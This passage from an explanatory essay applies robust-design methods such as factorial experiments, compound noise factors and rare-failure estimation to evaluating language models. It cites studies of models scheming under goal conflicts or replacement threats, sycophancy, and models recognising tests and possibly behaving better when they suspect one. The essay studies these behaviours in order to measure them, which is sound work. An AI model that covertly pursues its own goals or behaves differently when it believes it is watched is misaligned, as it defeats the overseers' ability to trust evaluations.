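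Four factors had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and the humans' goal, telling it not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. When a goal or a conflict had a clear effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference.

The analysis adds up the effects of the 12 factors on the log-odds scale, so it can't show whether an instruction against misbehaviour also weakens the effect of a goal conflict, which is what a developer would most like to know. Järviniemi and colleagues have released their data, so someone could estimate that interaction without running new experiments.

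Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to revise them until some appeared. Such revision can create false effects. Suppose a threat to replace the model makes no difference on average, but the misbehaviour rate varies between 0 and 10% with incidental details of wording. A researcher who tries many scenarios containing the threat will keep one with a rate near 10%. Deleting the threat changes the wording, the rate falls back towards 5%, and the threat seems to have doubled the rate. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

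*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lacked that protection. Its 400 scenarios had four factors: a long-term goal, pressure to pursue it, hints about how to do so, and oversight. Across five models, an explicit long-term goal increased scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the users don't share) more than the other factors did. But the researchers had kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in a version that included the goal and a light hint. Goals probably do matter, as the UK study also found, but this selection is likely to exaggerate their effect.

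### When failures are rare

Suppose the refund system reveals another customer's details in 0.5% of its answers. With 200 claims in each cell, the company should expect one failure per cell, and 37% of the cells will show none even if the true rate is the same everywhere.

Pooling the 16 cells gives limited help, because they should produce only about 16 failures in total. For a factor's effect to be significant at the usual 5% threshold, those failures must split at least 13 to 3 between its two levels. A factor that doubles the failure rate would produce such a split only about 17% of the time. Interactions are even harder to detect, because they divide the same 16 failures among four groups.

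The company needs roughly 70 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate. If 0.5% of answers fail, that takes 14,000 answers, which would cost about $500 at the GPT-5.5 prices used earlier. If one in 100,000 fails, it takes 7 million answers and about $250,000.

Seeing no failures is weak evidence too. If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, no failures in n independent trials rules out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make the same point in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. One of their examples is a test in which an OpenAI model never misbehaved in 2,800 runs. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, or a thousand failures in a million requests.

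Reichherzer and colleagues' own method makes the failure common, measures how often it occurs and extrapolates back. It needs one model from before safety training and one from after. At each word, the method reverses the change that training made to the word probabilities, then goes further in the same direction. In the main example, 2,000 runs of either model usually produced no failures, but with the change reversed far enough, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. The researchers then extend the logarithm of the failure rate in a straight line back to the original models, taking the slope from how quickly the probabilities of the failing answers change.

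In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. That is impressive for rates as low as one in 100,000, but an error of that size in each cell could easily hide the effect of a factor that doubles the rate. The method also needs the full word probabilities of both models, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually can't get. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs only one model. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards half-written answers that look likely to end in failure, but it too relies on the model's internal activations.

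Researchers can also measure something continuous instead of counting failures, as Taguchi's supporters recommend for factories. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer appears in a single try. The highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

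Engineers also have a continuous measure that doesn't need probabilities. Frey's MIT slides, *Operating Windows for Robust Concept Design*, define an operating window as the range of noise over which a product avoids every kind of failure. For a photocopier, those failures include feeding no sheet and feeding several at once. If a new design's window contains the old design's window, the new design is more reliable however the noise is distributed.

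A test of sycophancy could work the same way, by counting how many times a user has to repeat a false claim before the model agrees. If one system prompt raises that number from three to six on every question, that prompt is better whether or not users are persistent. Most trials would give a usable number, so the test could be small.

### Bundling the noise into one harsh condition

Low average variation doesn't guarantee a good worst case. Suppose a system fails 90% of the time on one wording in 10,000 and never on the others. The standard deviation of its failure rate across wordings is only 0.9 percentage points, so the system looks very robust. Harmful answers can also be likely overall even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

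One of Taguchi's techniques bundles the noise factors into a single compounded factor with two extreme levels, which makes the experiment smaller and moves it towards the worst case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Concept of Noise in Robust Design* describes a preliminary experiment that uses a 12-row table to find which of 11 noise factors have large effects, and in which direction. The engineer then combines the levels that raise the result into one condition, N1, and those that lower it into another, N2, and runs every row of the inner array under only these two conditions.

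For the refund company, N1 is a reworded claim in English and N2 is an original claim in Swahili, so the experiment needs eight cells instead of 16. The true scores are 89% for N1 and 63% for N2 without the decision criteria, and 87% and 81% with them. The company would still choose to include the criteria, but it would no longer learn that language was the reason.

This doesn't always work. Hou (2002), in *On the use of compound noise factor in parameter design experiments*, studied when it does, and Frey's slides give two conditions. Let βⱼ be the effect of noise factor j, and γᵢⱼ its interaction with control factor i. The first condition is that each βⱼ is at least as large as all of that noise factor's interactions put together, ignoring signs. Otherwise some control setting could reverse the noise factor's effect, and N2 would no longer be the harshest condition. The second is that,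 for every control factor i,

(Σⱼ βⱼγᵢⱼ) × (Σⱼ sgn(βⱼ)γᵢⱼ) > 0

where sgn(βⱼ) is +1 or −1, the sign of βⱼ. The first bracket gives the direction in which the control factor moves the variance, and the second gives the direction in which it moves the gap between N1 and N2. The two directions have to agree.

Suppose instead that listing the criteria reduced the effect of language from 15 points either side of the average to 5, but raised the effects of wording and layout from nothing to 6 points each. The variance would fall from 225 to 25 + 36 + 36 = 97. But the gap between N1 and N2 would grow from 30 points to 34, so the company would reject the criteria. That might be the right decision for a company that cares most about the worst combination of conditions.

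Compounding may do better in practice than Hou's conditions suggest. Frey describes a simulation of 100 systems with seven control factors and seven noise factors. None had truly extreme noise settings, and compounding found the best control setting in only about 7% of them, but it still achieved about 80% of the possible reduction in standard deviation. Singh is more cautious, concluding in *Comparative analysis of robust design methods* that compounding works only when a few effects dominate. Keeping the few most important noise factors separate achieved nearly 80% of the possible improvement in every kind of system Singh studied.

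The same prompt change can make one language model behave worse and another behave better. In the sycophancy study, directive control lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and the open Qwen3 models but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the UK study, irrelevant filler text made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less. An extreme condition built for one model might therefore be mild for another, so compounding suits a developer tuning one model better than an evaluator comparing several.

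Harsh conditions can also make rare failures common enough to count. If the refund system reveals customers' details in 10% of answers under N2, 200 claims give about 20 failures in that cell. The company would then know which settings help under harsh conditions, but would have to assume that they also help under ordinary ones.

### Users who look for failures

Some users of a language model respond to its design because they are trying to make it fail, whereas the humidity in a factory doesn't change when an engineer chooses a tighter connector. Litko notes in *Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Parameter Design Experiments* that finding the best settings depends on the laboratory's noise being representative of real use, and that the usual analysis assumes all users see the same noise. A user who searches for failures violates both assumptions.

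Two systems can have the same 1% average failure rate when one fails in 1% of attempts whatever the wording and the other always fails on one wording in 100 and never on the rest. Ordinary users would see little difference. Someone who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance of making either system fail at least once, but with the second system they would then have a wording that causes a failure every time, and they could share it. An experiment with five randomly chosen wordings would include no such wording 95% of the time.

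If the developer blocks that wording, the user can look for another. The frequency of each noise level then depends on the control settings, but the formula for transmitted variance treats it as fixed. Against such a user, the developer needs to know the failure rate under the best attack anyone can find. A table of noise levels chosen in advance can only give a lower bound on that rate. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are limited in a similar way because they assume that future queries resemble past ones.

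Red-teaming, in which people or models search for failures, fits this problem better. A factorial experiment can then use the successful attacks as levels of a noise factor to find which settings weaken several of them at once.

### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 746 transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each came from an evaluation or a real user. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an evaluation will make it look safer than it is. A model might instead behave worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

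This is a particular problem for robust design, because noise factors can change how artificial a prompt looks. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a 2 × 2 design to separate layout from purpose, presenting both test questions and real users' requests in benchmark and casual formats. The study trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish ordinary benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The classifier labelled 94.5% of the real requests in benchmark format as tests. When trained on all four combinations, it mislabelled only 7.2% of them. This shows that layout can mislead a classifier, but it doesn't show that layout changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) also suggests that larger models rely less on format.

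The scenario factors in the UK study also affected whether models recognised that they were being tested. In the Claude 4.5 models, a goal conflict raised the odds that the model mentioned being tested by a factor of up to about two. Oversight and the likely success of the misbehaviour had effects of similar size, although they influenced the misbehaviour itself much less.

An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. It believes 80% of plain prompts are real, but only 40% of prompts with headings and bullet points. The observed rates are 1.6% and 0.8%, so plain prompts look twice as dangerous, although the model misbehaves at the same rate with either layout when it believes the case is real.

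Comparisons between control settings are more reliable. A system prompt that halved the misbehaviour in cases the model believes are real would halve both observed rates, to 0.8% and 0.4%. This no longer holds if the system prompt itself makes the model suspect that the cases aren't real.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

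An evaluator can at least measure how often the model recognises the test in each cell, by reading its reasoning or asking it afterwards in a separate conversation. Discarding answers that mention a test is a poor substitute, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the discarded share would differ between cells. If recognition varies a lot with a noise factor, the evaluator can follow Devbunova and make "looks like a test" a separate factor, with realistic and artificial versions of each item at every level of the other noise factors.
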